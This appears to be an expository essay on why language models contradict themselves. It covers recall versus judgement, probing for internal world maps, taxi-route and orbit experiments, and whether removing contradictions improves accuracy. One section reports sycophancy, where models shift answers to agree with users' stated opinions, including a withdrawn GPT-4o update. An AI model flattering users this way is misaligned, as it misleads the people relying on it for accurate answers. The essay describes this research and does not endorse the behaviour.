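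The same heads seemed to check simple sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model appeared to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart, without first calculating the sum. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. They studied only a few prompts on a model that is now old, and failing to find a recall step doesn't prove that none exists.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a similar separation in four small models with up to 3.8 billion parameters. The models mostly calculated sums in their later layers but checked them in the middle layers, before the result was fully available. The check relied largely on whether the numbers matched as written in the solution. When the researchers copied information from the later layers back to earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

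A model can be better at producing answers than at judging them, or the reverse. Bertolazzi and colleagues studied sums that models can calculate but sometimes fail to check, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to judge an invented fact before they could recall it. During further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while judgement declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues saw the same order in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the facts with the least coverage, the models could neither recall a figure nor judge whether one was correct. With somewhat more coverage they could judge a figure but not recall it, and with the most coverage they could do both. In the middle range, a model might give a wrong score in one conversation and reject the same score in another.

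Greater capability may not close this gap. *UQ* (2025), a test based on unsolved questions, found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure of agreement. It compared the scores a model gave to a whole set of possible answers when producing an answer with the scores it gave when judging them, and found large differences in question answering and in tasks about word meaning.

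Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks we shouldn't expect a model's answers to reflect a single view. Quoted in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he compares a model to a book in which page five calls pizza the best food and page 17 calls pasta the best. It makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. On this view, a model that contradicts itself may be drawing on different parts of itself that nothing coordinates.

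The comparison with a book's pages explains how contradictions can arise, but it probably goes too far. The Decoder says that the mechanism for knowing that bananas are yellow is unconnected to the one for confirming it, but Kamath and colleagues found only that the two seem distinct. All of a model's answers also come from the same weights, whereas a book's pages cannot affect one another. Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a capable model's answers about a case from a single hidden number, which would be surprising if the answers were as independent as pages.

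### Sources and speakers that disagree

Training text contains errors, outdated facts and fiction, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting all of it. Suppose 70% of the texts that date a battle put it in 1410 and 30% put it in 1411, and nothing else in the texts helps predict which date will follow. A model minimizes its average loss by giving the two dates probabilities of 70% and 30%. Two random samples from this model would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Training on more text of the same kind would not reduce this disagreement, because the model already predicts the text as well as it can.

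Facts that change over time create a similar problem. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then trained them on sentences that gave a different answer. Afterwards, the models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports often don't either. Some of the accepted pairs may not be contradictions, since a disease can have two cures, but others are, such as two different winners of one competition.

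Text also comes from many kinds of speakers. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum essay, argues that a language model contains many partial models of the world and switches between them as the context changes, like an improvising actor changing characters. A question phrased like a physics exam might get the answer a physics student would give, and a small change in wording might get someone else's answer.

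The essay offers examples but no experiment, and a commenter objected to its main example, in which GPT-3.5 was asked about the energy of a ball from the Harry Potter books. The commenter argued that GPT-3.5 had kept fiction and reality apart, because it had made clear that the ball was fictional. The commenter blamed false answers on human feedback that rewards a guess over "I don't know". The author agreed that switching between characters doesn't explain everything.

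Later training also narrows the range of characters a model speaks as. Kauvar, in *Circuit Vignette*, describes how a model learns many characters in pretraining, and developers then make one of them, the Assistant, the default. A prompt can still override the default, for example by telling the model that it is a preschool student. A different answer in that role isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the user has asked for someone else's view, but it becomes one if the model switches characters without being told to.

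### Opinions in the prompt

A language model can change its answer to match a user's opinion, even when that opinion has no bearing on the facts. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they measure it by asking the same question while varying the opinion the user expresses. A sycophantic model may agree with one user who says the Rhine is longer than the Danube and with another who says the opposite.

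Human feedback can encourage a model to give contradictory answers to users with different opinions. Each user may rate the agreeable answer highly, and a reward based on one conversation at a time cannot reflect the conflict between the answers. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it was too sycophantic. Pres and colleagues propose training models to give the same answer whatever the user's opinion, although they cite a study in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

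An opinion can sometimes be useful evidence, as when a doctor comments on a diagnosis, so not every change of answer is sycophancy.

### Scattered errors and separate stores

Making answers agree is most likely to improve accuracy when the errors are scattered. Scoring each answer alone leaves such errors when training has corrected some questions more than others. Accidents of wording or sampling also produce them, as do users' opinions if they push the answer in different directions. If the errors are independent, many should cancel when the model combines its answers. Such cancellation is plausible for questions about places, where probes suggest that the model uses one approximate internal map for many answers.

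Sampling many answers to the reversed question and taking the most common would not have fixed the reversal curse in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, because the model had learned nothing useful in the reverse direction. Training would have to use the answer from the direction the model had learned to correct the reversed one. Training that rewarded only agreement could also make the two answers match by changing the correct one.

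The same applies where recall and judgement rely on separate mechanisms and only one of them works. Reasoning can sometimes connect the two without further training, because a model that writes down a fact can use it in the next step. But it has to retrieve the fact first. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could check the name Tom Cruise by recalling his mother, but only after generating that name.

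Disagreement in the training text is harder to classify. If mistakes in the sources are rare and varied, the most common answer will usually be right. But if most of the text is out of date or repeats the same mistake, agreement will favour the wrong answer, and connecting the model's separate stores of knowledge may spread the error further.

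## Is there an approximate world model behind the answers?

Self-consistency training can refine a model's picture of the world only if many of its answers draw on a shared picture. The best evidence that they do comes from geography. Researchers have extracted rough maps of the world from inside language models and reconstructed others from thousands of one-word answers. But a model doesn't necessarily use a map that researchers can extract from it, and smaller models have learned to give taxi directions without an accurate map and to predict orbits without a law of gravity. The evidence on language models somewhat favors several partial maps over a single one, but it doesn't settle the question.

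### Reading a map from inside a model

When a language model processes a place name, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether these numbers contain the place's location. They ran the names of almost 40,000 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through Llama 2 and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe, a small model that estimates a quantity from a larger model's activations by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The probe did this once for latitude and once for longitude.

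The probe also worked on places outside its training data, explaining 91% of the variation in their true coordinates for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A more flexible, nonlinear probe reached only 93%, so the model seems to encode location in a simple form. The locations were less accurate within smaller areas. Separate probes explained 86% of the variation for places in the United States and 36% for places in New York City.

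A probe can also add geography that the model lacks. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's position in training and put every place at the centre of the right country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then had the probe locate places in it. For each place, they measured the error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would score 50%. The average error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out.

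The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model might instead store membership in a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders. For New York City, leaving out a whole borough raised the error to 43%, little better than chance.

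Latitude and longitude also describe a flat map with edges, so two neighbouring islands on either side of the 180° meridian in the Pacific can have longitudes that differ by almost 360°. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained a probe to predict positions in three dimensions instead, using the same places and a later small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The predicted points formed a recognisable globe. Their average error, measured in a straight line through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 km), roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. This somewhat understates the error, because the test left out about 7,000 places the model assigned to the wrong country.

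A map with errors of this size could separate Austria from Spain, but it could not show whether Innsbruck is nearer to Munich or to Salzburg unless the errors shifted all three cities about the same distance in the same direction. Some of the error may come from the probe rather than the model.

### Asking whether each point is land or water

One can also draw a map using only the model's answers. In an informal experiment in August 2025, an online author gave many models the coordinates of points across the Earth and asked whether each point was over land or water. With a point every two degrees, this takes about 16,000 questions, each in a separate conversation. The colour of each point shows how the model divided its probability between "Land" and "Water". For models whose developers don't reveal these probabilities, the author estimated them from a few repeated answers.

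The maps became more detailed as the models grew. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, labelled the whole planet as land. The 7-billion-parameter version produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are. Larger models added a recognisable Africa and South America, and the best maps, including those from Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1, had fairly sharp coastlines.

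The smooth blobs suggest that a small model fills in unfamiliar points from nearby ones, which requires some internal representation of distance. If it had only memorised separate locations, its land should appear as spots around large cities, which texts mention most often. Larger models made more specific errors. One showed Australia much too large, and several failed to separate Madagascar from Africa.

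Some errors clearly had nothing to do with geography, such as a large cross on one map along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. Later training also affected the maps. A version of a Qwen model adapted for programming did much worse than the general version, and fine-tuning for chat dramatically changed the map of one OpenAI model. The maps therefore reflect both a model's knowledge and how it turns that knowledge into an answer.

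They may also understate the models' knowledge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study, GeoLLM, which found that language models hold enough geographic information to predict population density and average income. Prompts that gave only a latitude and longitude brought out very little of it.

At a finer scale, Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the elevation and federal state of 840 points spaced 10 km apart across Austria. Both models reproduced the general pattern of mountains and lowlands, but GPT-4o underestimated elevations by an average of 114 m and Gemini by 44 m. GPT-4o named the correct state for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. GPT-4o's errors formed a distorted map. It placed every point in Tyrol correctly, but about a quarter of the points it assigned to Tyrol were in other states, and it placed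 fewer than half of the points in Salzburg correctly.

### A readable map and a map in use

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, accepts Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejects their conclusion. He argues that activations can correlate with location without the model having a map. Dallas and Austin often appear together in sentences about Texas, for example, so word statistics alone contain some geographic information. Researchers had already extracted rough maps from text in 2009 with a much simpler method. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But a stronger correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information.

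Marcus quotes a test proposed by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist. Gurnee and Tegmark's map shows some North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Davis argues that if the model uses this map, the distance it gives between one of those cities and a correctly placed city should contain the same error, but he would bet heavily that it doesn't.

The test is good in principle, because if the model uses a map to answer questions, errors in the map should cause errors in its answers. But the test needs a reliable way to read the map. A probe might place a city in the Atlantic because it misread the activations, and in that case a correct answer about the city's distance from another would not be evidence that the model answers without using the map.

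Gurnee and Tegmark do have some evidence that the model uses location information. They found individual neurons whose activity tracked the locations of places, then switched off one neuron at a time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When a passage about Mount Etna ended with "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", switching off one such neuron cut the probability that the next word would be "Europe" to about a seventh. They also found a neuron that tracked dates. Setting it to different values changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film and book.

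This evidence is limited because the researchers report the passages that the change affected most, and because completing the sentence about Etna requires only the right continent. The experiment shows that location information can influence what the model writes, but not that its answers about distance, direction and coordinates all depend on one map.

### Good taxi directions from a bad map

Researchers can study the question more precisely in a small world that they know completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on taxi routes alone. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from the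 shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

All three models proposed a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. By the usual standards, the models seemed to have learned the city's layout.

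The researchers then added detours. At each step, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's turn with a random legal one, and the model had to continue to the destination from the new position. They also tested whether the models recognised when two routes led to the same place. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes, the same onward routes are open to both. A compression score, with a maximum of 1, measures how closely a model's predictions follow this rule.

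| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0.10 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.50 |

When the researchers changed about 1% of the turns in the detour test, the model trained on random walks was unaffected. Its share of valid routes fell to 74% only when they replaced three quarters of its turns. Quanta Magazine wrongly describes the test as blocking 1% of the streets, after which the model's performance collapsed.

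Even this model seemed to have an inaccurate map. Vafa and colleagues had it generate 6,400 routes and drew the streets that those routes would require, keeping every intersection in its true position. The map contained impossible streets, including some labelled "northwest" that ran east and others that would have to pass over other streets. Random errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

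### A good map that the model misreads

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over the moments when a taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave every intersection its own signal, and the signals identified a taxi's current position 99.7% of the time.

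They also showed that the model used the signals. In each of 200 tests, they chose two intersections one step from the same destination, where a taxi would need to make different turns to reach it. When the taxi reached the first intersection, they replaced that intersection's signal in the activations with the second's. The model then chose the correct turn for the second intersection in 93% of tests. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when they used signals from random intersections.

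The model gave bad directions because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in a limited space, so their signals overlap. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride if the taxi is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so a substantial part of the failure remained.

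Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The activations showed the right intersection for every route, but the model still failed the compression test on 94 of the pairs. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model's map is wrong, since output can also be inconsistent when the model uses an accurate map unreliably.

In the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections, compared with 99.6% in the model trained on random walks. The two models did contain a signal for the direction of the destination. Vafa and colleagues' probes had found the taxi's position in them more than 90% of the time, so the apparent quality of the map depends partly on how researchers measure it. But the models' performance also collapsed after a few detours, which suggests that they had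 no reliable map. The same kind of network, trained to predict the next step, can therefore learn an accurate map or manage without one, and this seems to depend mostly on the training data.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict accurately without learning the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers.

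In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

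*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply, reports that the original model could not learn a map of space because of how the researchers had turned coordinates into tokens. They had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so the model had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. With a better format and a context of only two past positions, a transformer learned a Newtonian model. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, which is needed to predict its motion with Newton's laws. With a longer context, the transformer learned a model like Kepler's, which describes the shape of the whole orbit. The reply used a simpler version of the task, but it shows that a model without Newton's law may have a different world model rather than none.

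Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on the board game Othello. They gave the models small new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. A model that had learned to represent the board should treat two games alike if they led to the same position. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, almost the same as an untrained one. It tended to confuse different positions that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained models to write out the board, the resulting boards often had some wrong squares but still had the right set of legal moves.

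That confusion doesn't prove that a model has no map. The taxi model trained on random walks also gave similar signals to intersections with the same legal turns, but its map was still accurate. Beckmann and colleagues think this similarity helps, because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn will usually still be legal.

### Whether a model's mistakes match

The taxi, orbit and Othello models never learned from ordinary text, so they show only what this kind of training can produce. Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its score on this test, called compression, was only 0.21.

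A model's mistakes are better evidence of a shared map than its correct answers. Separate records of the same fact will agree if both are right, but they are unlikely to contain the same mistake by chance. Suppose a model's internal map puts Innsbruck 50 km too far north. If every answer came from that map, the wrong answers would be consistent with each other. The model would give the distance to Munich, to the north, as about 50 km instead of 100, the distance to Verona, to the south, as about 255 km instead of 205, and Innsbruck's latitude as almost half a degree too high.

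Wolfram and Schein used this reasoning to test GPT-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025). The model made the same mistakes when they reworded a prompt or translated it into another language. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single world model.

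This is the most direct test of whether a language model's answers draw on a single map. The agreement across languages suggests that different versions of a question share some stored information, and that many of GPT-4o's mistakes are not accidents of phrasing. Texts in several languages could also contain the same mistake, but this would not explain why the mistake disappears when the question is asked in a different form.

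The disagreement between different prompts is harder to interpret. GPT-4o may have separate records for different kinds of question, or it may have one map and make mistakes when using it, as the taxi model did and as language models do when they mishandle negative longitudes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to look inside the model while it answers both kinds of prompt, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model.

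People are inconsistent in similar ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could raise or lower both groups' accuracy. Success on one problem often didn't carry over to another that seemed to need the same world model. When people saw the same problems again, their accuracy was moderately stable, so inattention and guessing don't fully explain their errors. Inconsistency across related questions is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks a world model, unless people lack one too.

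An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, looked for separate representations inside two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used three kinds of abstract problem: working out relative positions from clues, tracking a direction through several turns, and following instructions to move a point. Different kinds of problem shared only 12–18% of the internal features that responded to spatial information. When the researchers changed the activations in the middle layers during the point-moving problems, the model's answers shifted towards the position they had inserted.

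These results fit the idea of several partial maps, but they are weak evidence about stored geography. The prompts described imaginary layouts, so the models didn't have to recall where anything is. The models also performed poorly. Qwen correctly answered only about a quarter of the problems about turning, and the probes found almost no trace of direction in its activations. A more capable model might share more features across all three tasks.

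### Three possibilities

A language model may have one blurred map that most of its geographic answers draw on. The probes, the smooth continents and GPT-4o's repeated mistakes across languages all fit this view. Contradictions would then arise when the model misreads the map or miscalculates from it. Self-consistency training might reduce those errors, but distortions in the map would affect many answers consistently, so there would be no contradiction to correct. The training might also improve how the model reads the map without changing the map.

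A model may instead have several partial maps for different kinds of question, perhaps one for coordinates, another for which towns are near each other, and another for which region a place is in. This is the simplest explanation of Wolfram and Schein's results, and it would resemble the separate mechanisms that some models use to recall a fact and to judge it. Comparing the maps could reveal errors that can't be found from any one map. But, as with the reversal curse, training would have to use the more accurate record to correct the less accurate one.

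The remaining possibility is that a model has no map and relies on many local rules, such as "cities in Texas are south of cities in Oregon". Quanta Magazine compares this to expecting an elephant and finding a bit of snake, a chunk of tree and some rope. Enough local rules can give good answers to familiar questions, as the taxi models trained on shortest routes did. Self-consistency training would then have no map to refine, and it could make the rules agree on the training questions without improving the answers to others.

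Rules alone are unlikely to explain a model's answers about world geography, because they would not easily produce smooth continents or let a probe place a country missing from its training data in roughly the right direction. But the same model may have an approximate world model for some subjects and not for others. One taxi model trained on varied routes learned an accurate map, while the others, trained on narrower data, learned little more than a sense of direction. A language model could similarly have a usable map of the world's countries but only scattered facts about the streets of New York.

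## Does removing contradictions make beliefs more accurate?

Removing a contradiction in the right way always makes a set of probabilities more accurate, but the guaranteed gain is no larger than the contradiction. Any further gain depends on the errors in the answers. Reconciling the answers can cancel much of the error if their errors are independent, but there is no contradiction to remove if every answer is wrong in the same way. In forecasting experiments, more consistent models often forecast better, but making a single model more consistent has sometimes made its forecasts worse.

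### Coherent probabilities score better

Comparing the accuracy of two sets of probabilities requires a scoring rule, which gives each probability a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, uses the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.2425 for reporting 65%. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the forecaster would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.47 for reporting 65%, and would do better by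 exaggerating.

*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) compares Bruno de Finetti's two definitions of coherence. Under the first, probabilities are coherent if they allow no Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Under the second, they are coherent if no rival set of probabilities has a lower squared error whatever happens. Probabilities meet either definition exactly when they follow the rules of probability.

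Predd and colleagues proved that coherence is linked to accuracy under every proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a probability never makes the penalty jump. Any incoherent set of probabilities can be replaced by a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible case, while no coherent set can be improved on in this way. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), later proofs covered a wider class of scores but still assumed continuity.

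Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to claim A and 0.5 to its denial, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The table compares three ways of removing the contradiction, using the sum of the two squared errors as the penalty.

| | Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Move both equally | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
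| Keep the answer on A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Keep the answer on not-A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Moving both probabilities down by 0.1 lowers the penalty by exactly 0.02, whether A is true or false. The two probabilities can be plotted as a point on a square, where the coherent pairs form a diagonal between the corner for "A is true" and the corner for "A is false". The penalty is the squared distance from the point to the correct corner. Lowering both probabilities by 0.1 moves the point to the diagonal by the shortest path, which meets the diagonal at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, this reduces the squared distance to each corner by the square of the path's length, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

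The general proof follows the same steps. With more claims, the coherent sets form a solid shape whose corners are the possible combinations of true and false, and the replacement is the nearest point in that shape. Other scoring rules use a different kind of distance, so the replacement is a slightly different point.

### How much the theorem guarantees

For squared error, no replacement can guarantee a gain larger than the squared distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so removing a small contradiction guarantees only a small gain. In the example, a penalty of 0.72 remains if A is false, because the model still assigns A a probability above one half, and the contradiction did not show that this was wrong.

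The guaranteed gain is a squared distance, so it is tiny when the contradiction is small. If no probability in a set has to change by more than 0.002, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.000004 per probability. For changes of up to 0.2, it is at most 0.04.

The actual gain can be larger than the guaranteed one. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. The first might be that a city has more than two million people, and the second that it has more than one million. The nearest coherent answer is 0.75 for both. Switching to it lowers the penalty by 0.08 if the city has over two million people or under one million, and by 0.48 if it has between one and two million.

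The guarantee also depends on how the contradiction is removed. Keeping the model's answer on A and changing the other makes the total penalty much higher if A is false, while keeping the answer on not-A makes it higher if A is true. The only coherent pairs that have a lower penalty than the original answers whether A is true or false are those that give A a probability between about 0.588 and 0.608. Training that rewards a model only for making the two probabilities add up to 1 could lead it to any coherent pair.

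Training that removes only part of a contradiction still helps if it moves the answers in the right direction. Moving them halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, lowers the penalty by 0.015 in both cases, which is three quarters of the gain guaranteed by removing the whole contradiction.

### Fitting answers to a map

When answers have independent errors, the expected gain can be much larger. Suppose a model gives all 45 distances between pairs of ten cities, in an area small enough to treat as flat. A map of ten cities has 20 coordinates, but shifting the whole map north or east, or rotating it, leaves every distance the same. So 17 numbers are enough to determine all 45 distances, and most lists of 45 distances don't fit any map.

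Now suppose each distance has a small random error, independent of the others and of the same typical size, and we then find the map that best fits the distances. Errors can change the list of distances in 45 independent directions. In 17 of these, the distances still fit a map with some cities slightly out of place, so fitting cannot detect the error. In the other 28, the distances conflict, and fitting removes the error. On average, 17/45 of the squared error remains, so the typical error falls to √(17/45), or about 61%, of its original size. A typical error of 50 km would become about 31 km.

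| Cities | Distances | Numbers needed to fix the map | Typical error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 61% |
| 30 | 435 | 57 | 36% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 197 | 20% |

With three cities, almost any three distances form a triangle, so small errors cause no contradiction and fitting a map to the distances corrects nothing. Each further city adds only two unknown coordinates but a distance to every city already on the map. The more related questions a model answers, the more its answers can be used to correct each other.

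Lin and colleagues found a similar effect with comparisons instead of distances. They compared the true positions of the US states, reversed some of the comparisons at random, and had a program look for positions that fitted the resulting list. When they reversed only a few comparisons, the program recovered almost the true order. As they reversed more, up to about 30%, its error rate rose roughly in proportion.

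### Errors that leave no contradiction

If every distance is 10% too short, fitting a map to them doesn't help. The answers describe a smaller map that is perfectly consistent, so the best fit reproduces every wrong distance. Fitting can also miss an error about one city, for example when every answer comes from a map that puts Innsbruck too far north.

Real answers probably contain both independent errors and a shared shortfall. Suppose each is typically 50 km, giving a combined error of about 71 km. Fitting ten cities to a map reduces this to 59 km, and fitting 100 cities reduces it to 51 km. Adding more cities can't reduce the error below the 50 km shared shortfall.

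Shared errors also make a model look more accurate than it is. When errors are independent, the size of the conflicts indicates how much error remains, because the squared error left after fitting ten cities is on average 17/28 of the squared error removed. When all the errors are shared, there are no conflicts, so the same calculation would give zero remaining error.

Lin and colleagues imagine a world where every country is at the North Pole, an extreme case of beliefs that are consistent but false. Every distance between countries in that world is zero, so no two distances conflict. A model rewarded only for consistent distances could earn the full reward by answering "0 km" to every question.

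The problem was milder when they repaired real models' answers. After they removed the contradictions from GPT-4o's comparisons of US states, the resulting map resembled the real one, although some states were out of place. The map from Qwen2-7B, a small and much less consistent model, was close to random. Both maps were fully consistent, so the difference came from what the models already knew about the states.

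### The philosophers' dispute

Coherentist philosophers hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections. Agreement within a system of beliefs may not be evidence about the world outside it, and two systems can each be coherent while contradicting each other, as with the true map and the map that is 10% too small.

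These philosophers usually use "coherence" to mean that beliefs support each other, which requires more than following the rules of probability. The philosopher C. I. Lewis used the example of witnesses to explain why this support might matter. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because false witnesses could have told many different stories and would be unlikely to agree by chance.

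Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. After one witness, the named suspect has a 30% chance of being guilty. If a second witness independently names the same person, the chance rises to 62%, and a third raises it to 86%. But if the other two only repeat what the first one told them, the chance stays at 30%.

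Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, went further than Lewis. He argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses makes their story credible even when no single report deserves any trust. He gave a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptions do, in order to connect beliefs to the world.

Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 used probability theory to argue that BonJour was wrong about the witnesses. If each report on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, and the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, any number of agreeing reports leaves that probability unchanged. In the example, a witness who names the culprit only 10% of the time does no better than chance, and when two such witnesses agree, the suspect's chance of guilt is still 10%. Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) gives the usual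 reading of these results, which is that reports must individually support a claim before their agreement can add support.

The proof has not ended the dispute. Huemer later decided his argument was mistaken and proposed different definitions of independence and of a report without credibility, under which agreement can create support. But according to the encyclopedia, the original definitions are much more widely used. BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism.

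Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection in 1994. Adding a claim can make a set of beliefs more coherent while making it less likely that all of them are true. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains how both could be true. But all three claims can't be more likely to be true than the first two alone. A language model could similarly reconcile two conflicting answers by inventing a false third one.

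Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had left out part of the evidence. If someone has reported that Tweety is a penguin, one should take that report into account when judging all three claims. The three claims together can then be more probable than the first two were before the third report.

Two later proofs make it hard to state a general rule that coherence indicates truth. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assumed that all sources were independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. They found two sets of three claims where the first set is more probable than the second if the sources are fairly unreliable, but less probable if the sources are more reliable. A measure of coherence that depends only on the claims ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so its ranking must be wrong in one of them.

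Olsson's 2005 proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. It compares cases that differ in the probabilities assigned before the witnesses speak. For any measure that rates one case as more coherent than another, there is some initial level of trust in the witnesses at which the less coherent case is more probable. Greater coherence, however it is measured, therefore doesn't guarantee a greater chance of truth.

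More coherent sets of beliefs may still tend to be more probable, even though these impossibility results rule out a guarantee. The encyclopedia cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable. Philosophers also continue to propose new measures, and *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) defends one. The impossibility results don't affect the dominance theorem, because they concern degrees of mutual support, while the theorem concerns probabilities that break the rules of probability. Even critics of coherentism accept that a contradiction is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

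### Are a model's answers independent witnesses?

Lewis's argument applies to a language model only if each answer is better than chance and the errors are largely independent. Many answers about well-known places are better than chance. Independence is more doubtful, because all of a model's answers come from the same weights and training text.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reasoned that if several questions need the same piece of knowledge, a model that lacks it should get them right or wrong together. He found no detectable such pattern when he drew one model's answers independently, which at first sight suggests that errors are independent. A pattern appeared only when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

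But this result concerns the random part of a model's errors. If the weights are fixed and each answer is sampled separately, the answers are independent by design. If a model places Innsbruck too far north by the same amount in every run, that error can't produce a correlation between runs because it doesn't vary.

Many language models share some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one set of results for 71 models, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

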